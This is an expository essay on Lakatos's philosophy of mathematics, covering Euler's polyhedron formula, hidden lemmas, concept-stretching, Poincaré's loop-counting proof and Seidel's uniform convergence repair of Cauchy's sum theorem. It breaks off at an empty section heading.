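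Delta, now a convert, asks why the Teacher doesn't add the last requirement as well, to be safe. Gamma suspects that it follows from simplicity, and Epsilon has a proof that it does. Lakatos credits H. Reichardt with first proposing such a proof, in 1941. Alpha mocks the idea of incorporating every lemma, pointing out that the proof also relies on triangles having three edges. The class settles on adding only those lemmas that are neither obvious nor provable from the others.

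### The cylinder and hidden lemmas

Gamma then claims that his cylinder refutes the new theorem. It has three faces (two flat discs and a curved jacket), two circular edges and no vertices, so the sum is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Alpha protests that no serious mathematician would call a cylinder a polyhedron, and Delta tells him that he has become a monster-barrer.

The cylinder matters because it seems to satisfy both steps of the proof. If we remove the bottom disc, the rest stretches flat. A diagonal joins two vertices that are not neighbours, and a cylinder has no vertices, so it has no diagonals. Gamma concludes that every diagonal of the jacket splits it in two, because no diagonal fails to do so. Alpha objects that a statement about nothing is meaningless. Gamma replies that Alpha has already agreed that the statement's negation is false.

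Alpha says that everybody had taken two conditions for granted. The flattened surface had to stay in one piece, and a cylinder without its jacket falls into two discs. Each face also had to have a diagonal, or nobody could have divided it into triangles. These are hidden lemmas, unstated assumptions on which the proof depended. Alpha calls them "shrewd shorthand" for background knowledge. Gamma answers that before the cylinder came up, nobody could have imagined that these assumptions might fail, and that Alpha is rewriting history.

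Lakatos thought real mathematicians had done the same. J. C. Becker pointed out in 1869 that Cauchy had tacitly assumed that every polyhedron was simple, and called this an error. Ernst Steinitz later insisted that the exceptions could not have gone unnoticed. Poincaré wrote in 1893 that Euler had proved the formula for convex polyhedra, although Euler had stated it for all polyhedra.

Another pupil, Theta, compares Alpha's hidden lemmas to the hidden clauses that Alpha had ridiculed in Delta's definitions. The comparison is fair as far as honesty goes, but Delta's clauses weren't needed for the proof. Alpha's lemmas address a real failure, since Cauchy's proof stops at the cylinder's discs and jacket, which have no corners and therefore no diagonals.

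Gamma's case for the jacket is weaker than it looks, because the jacket is a ring-shaped face. If we mark one corner on each circle, the sum is 2 − 2 + 3 = 3, the same as for the cube on a cube. A line joining the corners along the jacket then adds an edge but leaves the jacket in one piece. The original cylinder therefore had two faults: a ring-shaped face, which adds one to the sum, and two edges without vertices, which subtract two. A solid hemisphere has only the second kind of fault. It has one circular edge, two faces without holes and no vertices, so its sum is 0 − 1 + 2 = 1. A better definition of "simply connected" would exclude the cylinder but not the hemisphere. To exclude the hemisphere, we also need the condition that edges end in vertices, which, according to Bağçe and Başkent, the class later adds to the theorem.

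Pólya had already proposed this condition as part of what "edge" means, and Lakatos classes the proposal as monster-barring in defence of a theorem. So the same clause can come from barring or from incorporation. To tell which, we have to know whether anyone found the clause by going through the proof, because the finished definition reads the same either way.

### The rules of the method

The pupil Lambda draws a general principle from the cylinder. A counterexample that refutes the theorem (a global one) must also refute some lemma (and so be local), and if it refutes none on the list, the list is incomplete. Lambda calls this the principle of retransmission of falsity, because a false conclusion means that some premise is false. So whether a counterexample counts as local depends on how far the class has analysed the proof. The cylinder was global but not local while the class had only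 two lemmas. Once the class adds a lemma that the cylinder violates, the cylinder is both global and local, and it no longer threatens the theorem.

Gamma thinks that any lemma the cylinder breaks will do. Lambda answers that they could then add "All polyhedra have at least 17 edges", which would exclude the cylinder but also the cube, which has 12. He says a suitable lemma must agree with the spirit of the thought-experiment. Gamma finds this too psychological, but we can say instead that there must be some step of the proof that we cannot carry out without the lemma. No step of Cauchy's proof depends on a solid having at least 17 edges.

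Lambda states the method of proofs and refutations as three rules, and the pupil Omega adds a fourth:

1. Try both to prove the conjecture and to refute it. List the non-trivial lemmas of the proof, and look for counterexamples to them as well as to the conjecture.
2. If a counterexample is global, discard the conjecture. Find a suitable lemma that the counterexample refutes, and put forward an improved conjecture with that lemma as a condition. Do not dismiss the counterexample as a monster, and make hidden lemmas explicit.
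3. If a counterexample is local, check whether it is also global. If it is, apply rule 2.
4. If a counterexample is local but not global, try to replace the refuted lemma with one that it does not refute.

The fourth rule is meant to stop the theorem's scope from shrinking. When Gamma removed a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube, the Teacher reworded the lemma. The class could instead have treated Gamma's case as an exception and restricted the theorem to solids whose flattened triangles all lie on the rim, but that would have excluded the cube, for which the formula holds.

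Under the first rule, people must attack a claim they are also trying to prove. This is uncomfortable, but it can turn up counterexamples that nobody would otherwise look for. Alpha says he found the picture frame by searching for a solid that would not lie flat. Lambda adds that without counterexamples people soon stop doubting a proof, and those who go on doubting it come to be seen as cranks.

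The philosopher Gregory Currie reviewed the whole project in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics* (1979), soon after Lakatos's book appeared. He points out that nobody can apply these rules mechanically and that they do not guarantee an interesting result. He also thinks that Lakatos relied too much on showing that the rules agree with history and did too little to defend them on their merits. The complaint is reasonable, because the history of Euler's formula gives the rules only modest support. Lakatos himself says that the step from a global counterexample back to the proof was "virtually unknown" in the informal mathematics of the early nineteenth century. The theorem that the rules produce is a better argument for them than this history.

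### Proof-generated concepts

"Simple" and "simply connected" are Lakatos's main examples of proof-generated concepts, but he never says exactly what makes a concept proof-generated. Appearing in a proof can't be enough, since almost any mathematical definition eventually appears in one. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, takes him to mean a definition that mathematicians need to prove a specific conjecture they consider valuable. In her view, such a definition gives us knowledge because we learn from it which notion the conjecture requires.

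The concept must be needed, which distinguishes "simple polyhedron" from "polyhedron with at least 17 edges". The conjecture must also be valuable, so nobody can justify a concept by inventing a pointless theorem and tailoring the concept to it. Werndl admits that she has no general account of what makes a conjecture valuable, so her definition leaves much to mathematicians' judgement. Euler's formula is easy to judge valuable because it relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces in solids of very different shapes.

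Werndl also agrees with Lakatos that monster-barring is an inferior way to deal with counterexamples. Her reason is that someone who redefines a term without looking at any proof does not know whether the conjecture is true even under the new definition, however elegant that definition looks. This differs from the usual complaint that monster-barring is ad hoc.

In Lakatos's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the watertight deduction comes at the end of a long debate in which people sharpen their concepts and proofs together, whereas textbooks state the definitions first and then prove the theorem. But the Teacher says that in mature theories, a proof may leave the conjecture exactly as it was.

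### Whether the theorem is now safe but trivial

If every refuted lemma becomes a condition, the theorem may seem to survive only by becoming weaker. In Currie's notation, the naive conjecture is ∀x(Px → Qx), where P means "is a polyhedron" and Q means "satisfies Euler's formula". The improved theorem is ∀x(P′x → Qx), where P′ combines the premises of the proof. The frame does not meet P′, so the theorem holds for it trivially, and no solid of that kind can refute it. The theorem also no longer uses the word "polyhedron", so Delta and Gamma can keep disagreeing about whether the frame is one without affecting whether the theorem is true.

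Alpha takes this to its limit. His "master-theorem" covers every polyhedron on which we can perform Cauchy's thought-experiment. Nobody will ever refute it, but it is hardly better than Baltzer's proposal, because to find out whether a solid qualifies we have to perform the experiment, and by then we know the count. The Teacher's theorem is more useful because we can recognise whole families of solids that meet its conditions. Any convex polyhedron is simple, for instance, since we can project its surface from a point inside onto a surrounding sphere, and its faces have no holes. So the formula holds even for convex polyhedra whose vertices, edges and faces nobody has counted. A theorem is less trivial if we can check its conditions without repeating the proof.

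Omega worries that the Teacher's conditions exclude some solids that satisfy the formula. The frame sawn from one block, with its two ring-shaped faces, fails both conditions, but the formula still holds because the tunnel lowers the sum by two and each ring raises it by one. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. Omega wants a theorem that covers every solid for which the formula holds and no others.

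The method does not guarantee safety from further counterexamples either. Bağçe and Başkent compare its difficulty to the problem of induction, because the class has incorporated only the lemmas for which it happens to have counterexamples. Alpha foresees ever stranger counterexamples and ever longer theorems. Lakatos notes that mathematicians usually avoid long theorems by writing long definitions, and that the definition of "ordinary polyhedron" in the 1962 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* fills 45 lines.

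### Whether formal proof ends the search for hidden lemmas

Lakatos thought that this search had no natural end, and that each new standard of rigour only moves the point at which mathematicians stop criticising and start to rely on what is familiar. Cauchy relied on the real numbers without noticing. Karl Weierstrass and his school spelled out the theory of real numbers, and later textbooks took the rational numbers for granted. Edmund Landau's 1930 textbook presupposed only logical reasoning and the German language. Lakatos remarks that at about that time Alfred Tarski showed that even natural languages such as German lead to contradictions, because people can use them to talk about the truth of their own sentences.

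Worrall and Zahar, who edited the 1976 book, argued against Lakatos that fully formal proof does end the search. Each step of a formal proof follows by a rule that depends only on logical words such as "all" and "not". For example, if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C. Whatever A, B and C mean, an A that is not C must either fail to be B or be a B that is not C. Any counterexample to the conclusion is therefore a counterexample to a premise. This is Lambda's principle, and the argument's logical form guarantees it here. Currie cites and agrees with the editors' remark that people can stretch the meaning of "polyhedron" as far as they like without affecting the validity of a proof.

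They are right about validity. A formal version of the theorem, for example, would have settled the argument over diagonals. In standard logic Gamma's empty statement is true, so Alpha would have had to write out his clause that there is at least one diagonal, since the derivation would have failed without it. Currie also answers Lakatos's gibe about dreary mechanical checking. He argues that a question can be important even if a machine can settle it, and he counts being able to determine definitely whether something is a proof among the major achievements of modern logic.

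Even with a formal proof, we still have to ask whether the premises are true of actual solids and whether the formal terms match what geometers meant. Currie reports that Lakatos turned to this problem of translation in a later paper. Lakatos suggested there that an informal theorem may count against a formal theory that contradicts it, although sometimes the informal theory has to change. Formal checking also does not find the best conditions by itself. The machine-checked proof of Euler's formula leaves nothing unstated between premises and conclusion, but it covers only convex polyhedra, the restriction Beta chose before he had looked at any proof.

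### Different proofs, different concepts

Proofs other than Cauchy's could also have shaped the theorem. Bağçe and Başkent describe one that uses photography. Suppose that a polyhedron has a face through which a camera can see the inside of all the others. The photograph is then a flat network, so we don't need to imagine the surface as rubber. Lakatos's pupil calls such solids "quasi-convex" and concludes that quasi-convex polyhedra with simply connected faces satisfy the formula. A solid bent into a long spiral is simple but not quasi-convex, so Cauchy's proof covers it but the camera proof does not. Poincaré's proof uses vector algebra. According to Currie, it accounts for star polyhedra and incidentally for the cylinder, but not for polyhedra that are not simply connected.

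So one naive conjecture can lead to several proof-generated concepts. This raises some difficulty for Werndl's definition, because we need the concept "simple" for Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula, but not to prove the formula for a cube or a pyramid. A sceptic might conclude that Lakatos has only replaced an arbitrary choice of definition with an arbitrary choice of proof.

That seems too strong. Once we have chosen a proof, we can't choose what it requires, and no redefinition will make the frame lie flat. We can also compare proofs by what they cover and explain, as with the spiral. Still, a proof-generated definition need not be the only good one, and a better proof may give mathematicians a reason to replace it.

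### Three questions for a revised definition

Lakatos's complaints about monster-barring and Werndl's reason for ranking it below proof-generation suggest a test for other cases. The three questions below summarize that test, though neither Lakatos nor Werndl states them in this form.

1. Does the revision come from a broken step of the argument?
2. Does the claim then hold for the new concept?
3. Is the excluded case still explained?

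Jonquières barred the picture frame by requiring that through any point at least one plane should cut the solid in a single polygon. No step of Cauchy's proof involves cutting a solid with planes, so this test does not come from a broken step. The formula can also fail for a solid that passes the test. Any plane through the vertical axis of the cube on a cube cuts it in a single polygon, and every point lies on such a plane, yet the sum for that solid is 3, not 2. (Jonquières avoided this by drawing extra edges on the ring-shaped face.) The test detects the opening in the frame but does not explain why an opening should affect the number of vertices, edges and faces.

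The Teacher excludes the same frame because it is not simple. This revision does come from a failed step of the proof, flattening the surface. The claim holds for simple polyhedra whose faces are simply connected and whose edges end in vertices, but simplicity alone is not enough, as the cube on a cube showed. The explanation is better but incomplete. The two loops show why the frame's surface will not lie flat, and hence why Cauchy's argument does not apply to it, but not yet why the sum for the frame is 0 rather than some other number.

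## Widening the concept of polyhedron

The Teacher's theorem gives V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron with simply connected faces. It does not cover the mitred picture frame, which is not simple. This is disappointing because the class had started from a wider question. Every polygon has V = E, and the pupils wanted to know whether V, E and F are similarly related in polyhedra. Lakatos's pupil Zeta reminds the others of this, and says that they took up the number 2 only because the first solids they counted happened to give it, and that solids for which V − E + F is 0, −6 or 28 are just as interesting.

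Omega would rather finish explaining why some polyhedra satisfy Euler's formula, and the frame sawn from one block puzzles him most. Zeta replies with Pólya's remark that a more ambitious problem can be easier to solve than the original.

### A formula with terms for tunnels and rings

Beta wants to add the awkward solids to the class's table and look for a new formula that fits them all. Sigma thinks this is hopeless, because the sum can take any value once the table includes solids with cavities, tunnels or rings. Zeta builds polyhedra up from a single polygon instead of using a table.

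A single polygon has V = E and F = 1, so V − E + F = 1. Suppose we attach a second polygon with m sides along a run of k edges. Those edges and their k + 1 vertices are already there, so the new polygon adds m − k − 1 vertices, m − k edges and one face, and the sum stays at 1. We can keep attaching polygons this way until a single opening is left. The polygon that closes it adds a face but no edges or vertices, which brings the sum to 2. Lakatos calls this deductive guessing. Zeta arrives at Euler's formula by proving it, without having counted the parts of any solid.

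Zeta then pastes finished polyhedra together, as we can do with the mitred frame. If we pull the frame apart at two opposite corners, we get two L-shaped pieces, each with 12 vertices, 20 edges and 10 faces, and 12 − 20 + 10 = 2. Pasting them together at one end merges four pairs of vertices and four pairs of edges, which cancel in the sum, and removes two faces, so the sum for the joined piece is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. Pasting the other two ends together closes the frame and removes two more faces, so the sum drops to 0. Each further tunnel also lowers the sum by 2, so a polyhedron with T tunnels has V − E + F = 2 − 2T.

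Ring-shaped faces raise the sum. On the front of the mitred frame, four lines run from the inner corners to the outer ones. If we rub out one of them, two faces merge, so E and F both fall by one and the sum stays the same. The second and third lines behave alike. The fourth has the same face on both sides, so when we rub it out E falls, F does not, and the sum goes up by one. Doing this on the front and the back turns the mitred frame into the sawn one. In general,

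V − E + F = 2 − 2T + R,

where R is the number of lines we would have to draw to turn every face with holes into faces without them (one line for a plain ring, two for a face with two separate holes). The frame with 16 faces has T = 1 and R = 0. The formula gives 0, which agrees with 16 − 32 + 16. The frame with two ring-shaped faces has T = 1 and R = 2, and the formula gives 2, which agrees with 16 − 24 + 10. (The journal version of the dialogue has 8 faces for the second frame, and a sum of 1 for the cube on a cube. Both must be slips, since the formula requires 10 faces for the one and a sum of 3 for the other.) For a solid with a cavity we work out the sum for each surface and add the results, so the hollow cube gives 2 + 2 = 4.

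Lhuilier had guessed a very similar formula in 1812–13, with terms for cavities, tunnels and "inner polygons", the polygons lying inside a face. Lakatos says that Lhuilier could prove the part about inner polygons but seems to have been unable to prove the part about tunnels. The formula was also slightly wrong, because two inner polygons that share an edge make only one hole in their face and should count once. Tunnels are harder to count. If a block has a Y-shaped tunnel with three mouths, one person may see a single branching tunnel and another may see two or three.

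Reinhold Hoppe found a way round this in 1879 by imagining the solid as soft clay. If we cut the frame through at one mitre, it stays in one piece. The cut duplicates four vertices and four edges and adds two faces, which raises the sum by 2. The result is a bent bar with a sum of 2, so the frame's sum must have been 0. Hoppe kept the word "tunnel" but defined the number of tunnels, T, as the largest number of cuts that leave the solid in one piece. The block with the Y-shaped tunnel stays in one piece after two well-chosen cuts but not after a third, so T = 2, however many tunnels it appears to have.

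When Sigma starts on the twin tetrahedra, Gamma asks him to stop "this flood of pretentious trivialities". Gamma had reason to worry. In 1869, after many years of work, J. C. Becker announced that he had settled the subject, then learned that Lhuilier had known all of it more than fifty years before. Becker added a term from Camille Jordan and ended his next paper by admitting that Johann Listing's version was wider still.

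### Logical and heuristic counterexamples

The frame no longer refutes any of the Teacher's claims, but Lakatos still wants to call it a counterexample, so he distinguishes two kinds. A logical counterexample shows that a claim is false, as the cylinder did while the theorem had only two conditions. A heuristic counterexample shows that a true claim covers too little. Zeta adds a fifth rule to the method, which is to respond to counterexamples of any type by looking for a deeper theorem to which they are no longer counterexamples.

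Alpha protests that the others are expanding the word "counterexample" to protect their theory that all knowledge grows through criticism. Later he complains that they even include counterexamples with "zero life-time", meaning ones that somebody explains in the act of finding them, as Zeta did when he pasted a frame together. His objection seems partly right. Pythagoras's theorem doesn't cover pentagons, but nobody would call a pentagon any kind of counterexample to it. To call the frame a heuristic counterexample, we need some reason to expect that one theorem can cover both the frame and the cube. The pupils had one, since they had asked about polyhedra in general, and the formula with T and R showed that their expectation was sound.

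That formula also shows that Zeta was right, against Omega, about solids with ring-shaped faces. Zeta had warned that obeying Euler's formula might be an accidental property of some polyhedra, in which case it would not be worth tracing the line between those that obey it and those that don't. The sum is 2 whenever R = 2T, so the sawn frame obeys Euler's formula only because two effects cancel.

### Whether the monster-barrer cheated

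Late in the dialogue, a pupil called Pi disputes the class's accusation that Delta had shrunk the concept of polyhedron to save his theorem. Pi says the refuters had enlarged it. When Euler stated his formula, people used the word "polyhedron" for convex solids and a few with dents, and nobody was thinking of solids with tunnels. The formula was true of everything they had in mind, and Cauchy's proof worked for all of it. Then the refuters applied the word to new objects and showed that the formula failed for them. Lakatos calls this concept-stretching, and says it usually goes unnoticed because everybody's usage shifts together.

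On this account, Delta was unlucky to start from Legendre's definition of a polyhedron as any solid bounded by flat faces. Legendre had ordinary solids in mind and did not realise how much else his definition let in. Delta had to add a clause to exclude each unwanted solid, so he seemed to retreat while he was defending the same solids all along. Pi imagines that the first definition had been narrow. The refuters would then have had to write the long definitions, to include "complex polyhedra" made by soldering real ones together at matching faces. Poinsot actually did something like this in 1809, when he redefined "convex" to bring star polyhedra into the class of convex regular solids.

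Gamma withdraws the accusation, and Delta asks who was dishonest now. But Lakatos writes in a footnote that Pi's history is false as it stands, since Kepler had widened the class of regular polyhedra with his stars long before Euler. Arthur Fine, in *Conceptual Change in Mathematics and Science* (1981), describes Lakatos's work as a play within a play, whose main character speaks from the footnotes and comments on the classroom drama. Here that character corrects Pi, but only about star polyhedra. Lakatos also reports that nobody before Lhuilier had mentioned a dented polyhedron that was not simple, which supports Pi on the frame.

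Pi's defence is convincing for someone who had learned the word in Euler's time and said "I meant" in good faith. It is less convincing for Jonquières, who wrote long after Lhuilier and Hessel and could hardly claim to be only reporting what "polyhedron" meant. It is also doubtful that the old usage settled whether a frame is a polyhedron. Euler had probably never considered frames, and there may be no fact about whether he would have called them polyhedra. If so, neither Delta nor Gamma was cheating, because both were deciding a question that earlier geometers had left open.

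The complaint that Delta learned nothing from the proof still stands, and Pi's argument strengthens it in one respect. Alpha had credited Delta with a better theorem hidden behind the old wording. But if Delta's concept never changed, as Pi argues, his theorem is no better than the original conjecture, and Gamma now says that monster-barring merely translates one definition into another. The refuters at least made people find out what Cauchy's proof depended on. Beta remarks that someone who knew only the old solids would have found every step of the proof obvious and never turned any of them into a condition.

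### Poincaré's proof

The pupil Epsilon has a deeper proof, which Lakatos kept for the second chapter. It uses vector algebra and comes from papers that Poincaré published in 1893 and 1900, but its main idea requires only counting. According to Currie, the aim in the dialogue is to reach terms so well known that nobody can legitimately stretch them.

A chain is any selection of pieces of one kind, such as some of the edges or some of the faces. To add two chains, we keep the pieces that occur in exactly one of them. The boundary of an edge consists of its two end vertices, and the boundary of a face consists of the edges around it. The boundary of a chain is the sum of the boundaries of its pieces. For example, the three faces that meet at a corner of a cube have a circuit of six edges as their boundary. The three edges that meet at that corner are not part of the boundary because each lies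 on two of the faces.

A loop is a chain of edges with no boundary, which means that an even number of its edges meet at every vertex. Loops are independent if none is a sum of others. To count the independent loops on a solid, choose V − 1 edges (7 on a cube) that connect all the vertices without forming a loop. Each of the remaining E − (V − 1) edges closes exactly one loop with the chosen ones. These loops are independent, because each contains an edge that the others lack, and every other loop is a sum of them. The solid therefore has E − V + 1 independent loops, or 5 for a cube.

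The edges around each face also form a loop, which gives F boundaries, but they are not all independent. Every edge lies on two faces, so all the edges cancel when we add the boundaries of all the faces, and any one boundary is the sum of the others. There is no further dependence, because a set of faces whose boundaries cancel must include every neighbour of each of its members, and is therefore the whole surface. This leaves F − 1 independent boundaries, again 5 for the cube.

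Suppose now that every loop on the solid is the boundary of some set of faces. Then the two counts must agree, and

E − V + 1 = F − 1, which rearranges to V − E + F = 2.

The two counts disagree on the mitred frame, which has 32 − 16 + 1 = 17 independent loops but only 16 − 1 = 15 independent boundaries. The two extra loops are the ones that kept the frame from lying flat, one along all four bars and one round a single bar. A closed path that enters a patch of surface must also leave it, so it crosses the patch's boundary an even number of times. These two loops cross each other once, so neither can be a boundary. The shortfall of two lowers the sum from 2 to 0, an explanation that the term "simple" did not provide.

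| Solid | V, E, F | Independent loops | Independent face boundaries | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8, 12, 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Great stellated dodecahedron | 20, 30, 12 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Mitred frame | 16, 32, 16 | 17 | 15 | 0 |
| Urchin | 12, 30, 12 | 19 | 11 | −6 |

The proof covers the great stellated dodecahedron because it does not matter here whether faces cross.

Currie's remark that the proof does not account for polyhedra that are not simply connected is fair as applied to the theorem, which requires every loop to be a boundary. But if we drop that requirement and keep track of how far each polyhedron falls short of it, the same counting accounts for them too. It also shows where the 2 comes from. The edges contribute one unit because they form a single connected network, and the faces contribute the other because there is a single set of them whose boundaries cancel.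 In the twin tetrahedra, each tetrahedron has its own such set, so the sum is 3. In the cube on a cube, the sum is also 3, because the edges of the small cube are not connected to those of the large one and so form a second network. The cylinder has no vertices, so it has no network to count. Its two circular edges are loops that bound the discs, and the sum is 1.

### What "polyhedron" has become

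For this proof, a polyhedron can be just a table of which vertices belong to which edges and which edges belong to which faces. It need not be solid or have flat faces.

Cauchy's proof had already widened the concept of polyhedron, though he did not notice because he imagined a rigid surface rather than a rubber one. With a rubber surface, the proof also works on a globe with a political map, as long as no country or sea is ring-shaped. Crelle saw in the 1820s that the faces could be bent, but he kept the edges straight. In 1861 Arthur Cayley remarked that curved edges would make no material difference. Pi therefore denies that lemma-incorporation narrows a theorem. The condition "simple" excludes the frame, which counted as a polyhedron only because the concept had been stretched, and it admits the globe, which nobody would have called a polyhedron before.

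Pi goes further and says that the old concept has disappeared without trace, so the theorem is now about "Cauchy objects" rather than polyhedra. Beta thinks the new concept is an improved version of the old one, while Theta calls it a totally different one. Pi overstates the change, because cubes and pyramids still fall under the new concept and the theorem still holds for them. But he is right that the proofs have moved the concept's boundaries.

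Mathematicians treated the terms of Lhuilier's classification differently. They replaced tunnels with connectedness, which we measure by cuts, and inner polygons with ring-shaped faces, in which they later lost interest. They dropped cavities when they turned from solids to surfaces, because a solid with a cavity has two separate surfaces, which they could treat individually. Delta had made much the same point when he first defined a polyhedron as a surface, and Lakatos notes that this monster-barring definition thus became a proof-generated one.

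### Where stretching should stop

The pupil Kappa uses concept-stretching to attack every theorem at once. He says that any statement is true if we read its terms narrowly enough and false if we read them widely enough. Gamma challenges him to refute the theorem in its latest form, with all its conditions. Kappa responds by widening the meaning of "stretch". The tetrahedra joined along an edge will lie flat if we split the shared edge in two, and he counts that as stretching. Gamma objects that stretching may not send one point to two places, and Kappa calls this a narrow, dogmatic reading. He also argues that two and two can make five, because two articles that weigh two pounds each weigh five pounds when delivered in a one-pound box.

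Theta looks for a limit to how far critics can stretch concepts. We can agree to let them stretch some words of a statement and hold the others fixed. If no stretching of the first group makes the statement false, it is logically true with respect to that group. Lakatos takes this idea from Bernard Bolzano's work of 1837. By the 1930s logicians widely agreed on a short list of words to hold fixed, though Alfred Tarski wondered whether the division between fixed and stretchable words was natural. Lakatos reads a result of Popper's as showing that we can't let critics stretch any more of the fixed words without giving up basic principles of rational discussion. But logicians had already changed one of them, "all", which used to imply that there was something for the statement to be about. Mathematicians dropped this implication, and Gamma's argument about the cylinder's diagonals relied on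 the change.

Currie accepts the distinction as a way to define logical truth but thinks it answers the wrong question. "Polyhedron" is one of the words we may stretch, and we still need to know when to stop stretching it. If we could stretch it arbitrarily, we might have to count continuous functions as polyhedra, define their faces and edges, and investigate V − E + F for them. He says Lakatos does not distinguish mathematically interesting stretching from the "merely vexatious" kind. Currie doubts that a general criterion is possible. He can only suggest that interesting stretching leads to significant growth and new conjectures, which he admits is hardly satisfactory.

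Pi gives part of an answer in the dialogue. He calls an odd case that nobody can yet explain a freak, and says it becomes a theoretical counterexample once an extended proof covers and explains it. By that test the frame was worth admitting, because Zeta's pasting produces it and predicts its sum. Continuous functions fail the test because no step of any of these proofs applies to them. Pi thought the cylinder would remain a freak for Zeta, whose construction starts from a vertex, but Poincaré's proof covers it.

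The test doesn't deal with triviality, however. We can extend the formula to the twin tetrahedra, but Gamma still thinks this achieves nothing. He suggests that mathematics should have critics, as literature does, to develop taste through public argument. Taste may be the only way to judge triviality, in which case Currie's complaint stands.

Another objection, from David Corfield's *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, is that Lakatos gives no clue to how concepts can still change once a theory has axioms. Poincaré's proof suggests one way. Its conditions, for instance that every edge lies on exactly two faces, work much like axioms, and mathematicians can vary them one at a time. If they drop that condition, the tetrahedra joined along an edge count as a polyhedron. The number of independent loops stays the same, but the number of independent face boundaries changes from F − 1 to F − 2. Varying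 a condition in this way shows which steps of the proof survive, whereas Kappa's stretching of "stretch" did not.

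## Uniform convergence and two other definitions from analysis

Lakatos's second case study, *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations* (reprinted 2015), comes from analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits and continuous functions. The study starts with a claim Cauchy made in his 1821 textbook *Cours d'analyse*, ten years after his proof about polyhedra.

A function of x is continuous if small enough changes in x keep the change in its value as small as we like, so its graph has no jumps. A series converges if its partial sums (the totals after one term, two terms and so on) approach a fixed number. Cauchy claimed that if the terms of a series are continuous functions of x, its sum is also continuous wherever the series converges.

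Each partial sum is continuous, because adding finitely many continuous functions gives a continuous function. So the claim reduces to one about limits, that if f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on are continuous, and their values approach those of a function f, then f should also be continuous.

### Cauchy's proof and a sum that jumps

nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*, an entry in a wiki for mathematicians, reconstructs the argument. We want f(x + h) to be close to f(x) when h is small. We know little about f directly, so we go by way of one of the functions fₙ:

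|f(x + h) − f(x)| ≤ |f(x + h) − fₙ(x + h)| + |fₙ(x + h) − fₙ(x)| + |fₙ(x) − f(x)|.

The first and third terms on the right are the errors from replacing f with fₙ, and they are small when n is large. The middle term is small when h is small, because fₙ is continuous. All three terms are then small, so the left side is small, and f is continuous.

In 1826 Abel pointed to the series

sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …

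For every φ between −π and π, the sum is φ/2. At φ = π every term is zero, so the sum is 0, but it is close to π/2 just below π and close to −π/2 just above. The sum therefore jumps at π, even though every term is continuous and the series converges everywhere. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) quotes Abel's remark that Cauchy's theorem seems to "suffer exceptions". According to nLab, Joseph Fourier already knew of some such series, so, as with Poinsot's urchin, people had the means to refute the theorem before Cauchy proved it.

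The powers x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1, behave in the same way and are easier to calculate with. (They are the partial sums of the series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + …) The powers shrink towards 0 when x is less than 1 and all equal 1 when x is 1. Their limit f is therefore 0 everywhere except at x = 1, where it jumps to 1.

### Abel's retreat and Seidel's repair

In a passage that Lakatos quotes, Abel complains of analysts' "miserable way of inferring from the special to the general" and says that they had seldom run into trouble because they had mostly dealt with power series, which have the form a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … He proposed to keep to these. This is exception-barring, and Currie calls it too drastic because the theorem also holds for many functions that have no power series. For example, the series cos x + ¼ cos 2x + ⅑ cos 3x + … has a continuous sum with a sharp corner at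 x = 0. No power series can produce a corner inside the interval where it converges, so Abel's restriction excludes this series.

In 1847 Philipp Seidel went back to Cauchy's proof and looked for the step that fails. We can find it with the powers of x. Compare the point 1 with a nearby point 1 − h. The three terms on the right of Cauchy's inequality are now

(1 − h)ⁿ,  1 − (1 − h)ⁿ  and  0.

The first two add up to 1, so they can't both be small. If h is 0.01, choosing n = 10 brings the second down to about 0.10 but leaves the first at 0.90. Choosing n = 230 brings the first just below 0.10 but raises the second to just over 0.90. Cauchy needed an h small enough for his n and an n large enough for his h, and here no pair meets both conditions.

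The functions fₙ converge to f *pointwise* if, for every x and every ε > 0, there is a number N such that |fₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε whenever n ≥ N. This N may differ for each x. The functions converge *uniformly* if, for every ε > 0, a single N works for all x. For the powers of x and ε = 0.1, the smallest N is as follows.

| x | Smallest N |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 2302 |

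The required N grows without limit as x approaches 1, so no single N works for every x. For every n, xⁿ equals ½ at some x below 1. This x is about 0.933 for n = 10 and about 0.9993 for n = 1000. The powers of x therefore converge pointwise on the interval from 0 to 1, but not uniformly. On the interval from 0 to 0.9, they do converge uniformly to 0, since N = 22 works at x = 0.9 and at every smaller x.

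With uniform convergence, we can make the choices in Cauchy's proof one after the other. Given ε, we first choose n so large that fₙ is within ε/3 of f at every point. This makes the first and third terms small for any h. We then choose h small enough that this fₙ changes by less than ε/3. The three terms add up to less than ε, and the theorem follows.

The new definition does well on the three questions from the discussion of polyhedra. It comes from a proof step that failed, the theorem holds for it, and it explains the jump in the excluded case, where convergence becomes arbitrarily slow as x approaches 1. As with "simple" polyhedra, though, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The functions xⁿ − x²ⁿ converge to 0 everywhere from 0 to 1, so their limit is continuous, but each of them reaches ¼ somewhere in that range, so they do not converge uniformly.

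Cauchy's proof has a second repair, so even a single failed step does not determine a single new concept. Seidel made n independent of h. nLab points out that one can instead make h independent of n, by requiring that for each x and ε a single h keep the change in every fₙ below ε. Mathematicians thought of this repair later, and they call such a family equicontinuous. It covers some cases that Seidel's does not. The functions x/n on the real line converge to 0, but not uniformly, since x/n equals 1 at x = n. They are equicontinuous because none of them is steeper than x itself.

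Uniform convergence became the more famous of the two, partly because other proofs turned out to need it. Lakatos lists this as a further stage of his method, in which people check whether a newly found lemma is also hidden in the proofs of other theorems. For example, functions can converge to a limit at every point without the areas under their graphs converging to the area under the limit. The functions n²xⁿ(1 − x) converge to 0 at every x from 0 to 1, but the area under each is n²/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which approaches 1. If functions converge uniformly on that interval, the areas do converge to the area under the limit.

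### The twenty-six years before Seidel

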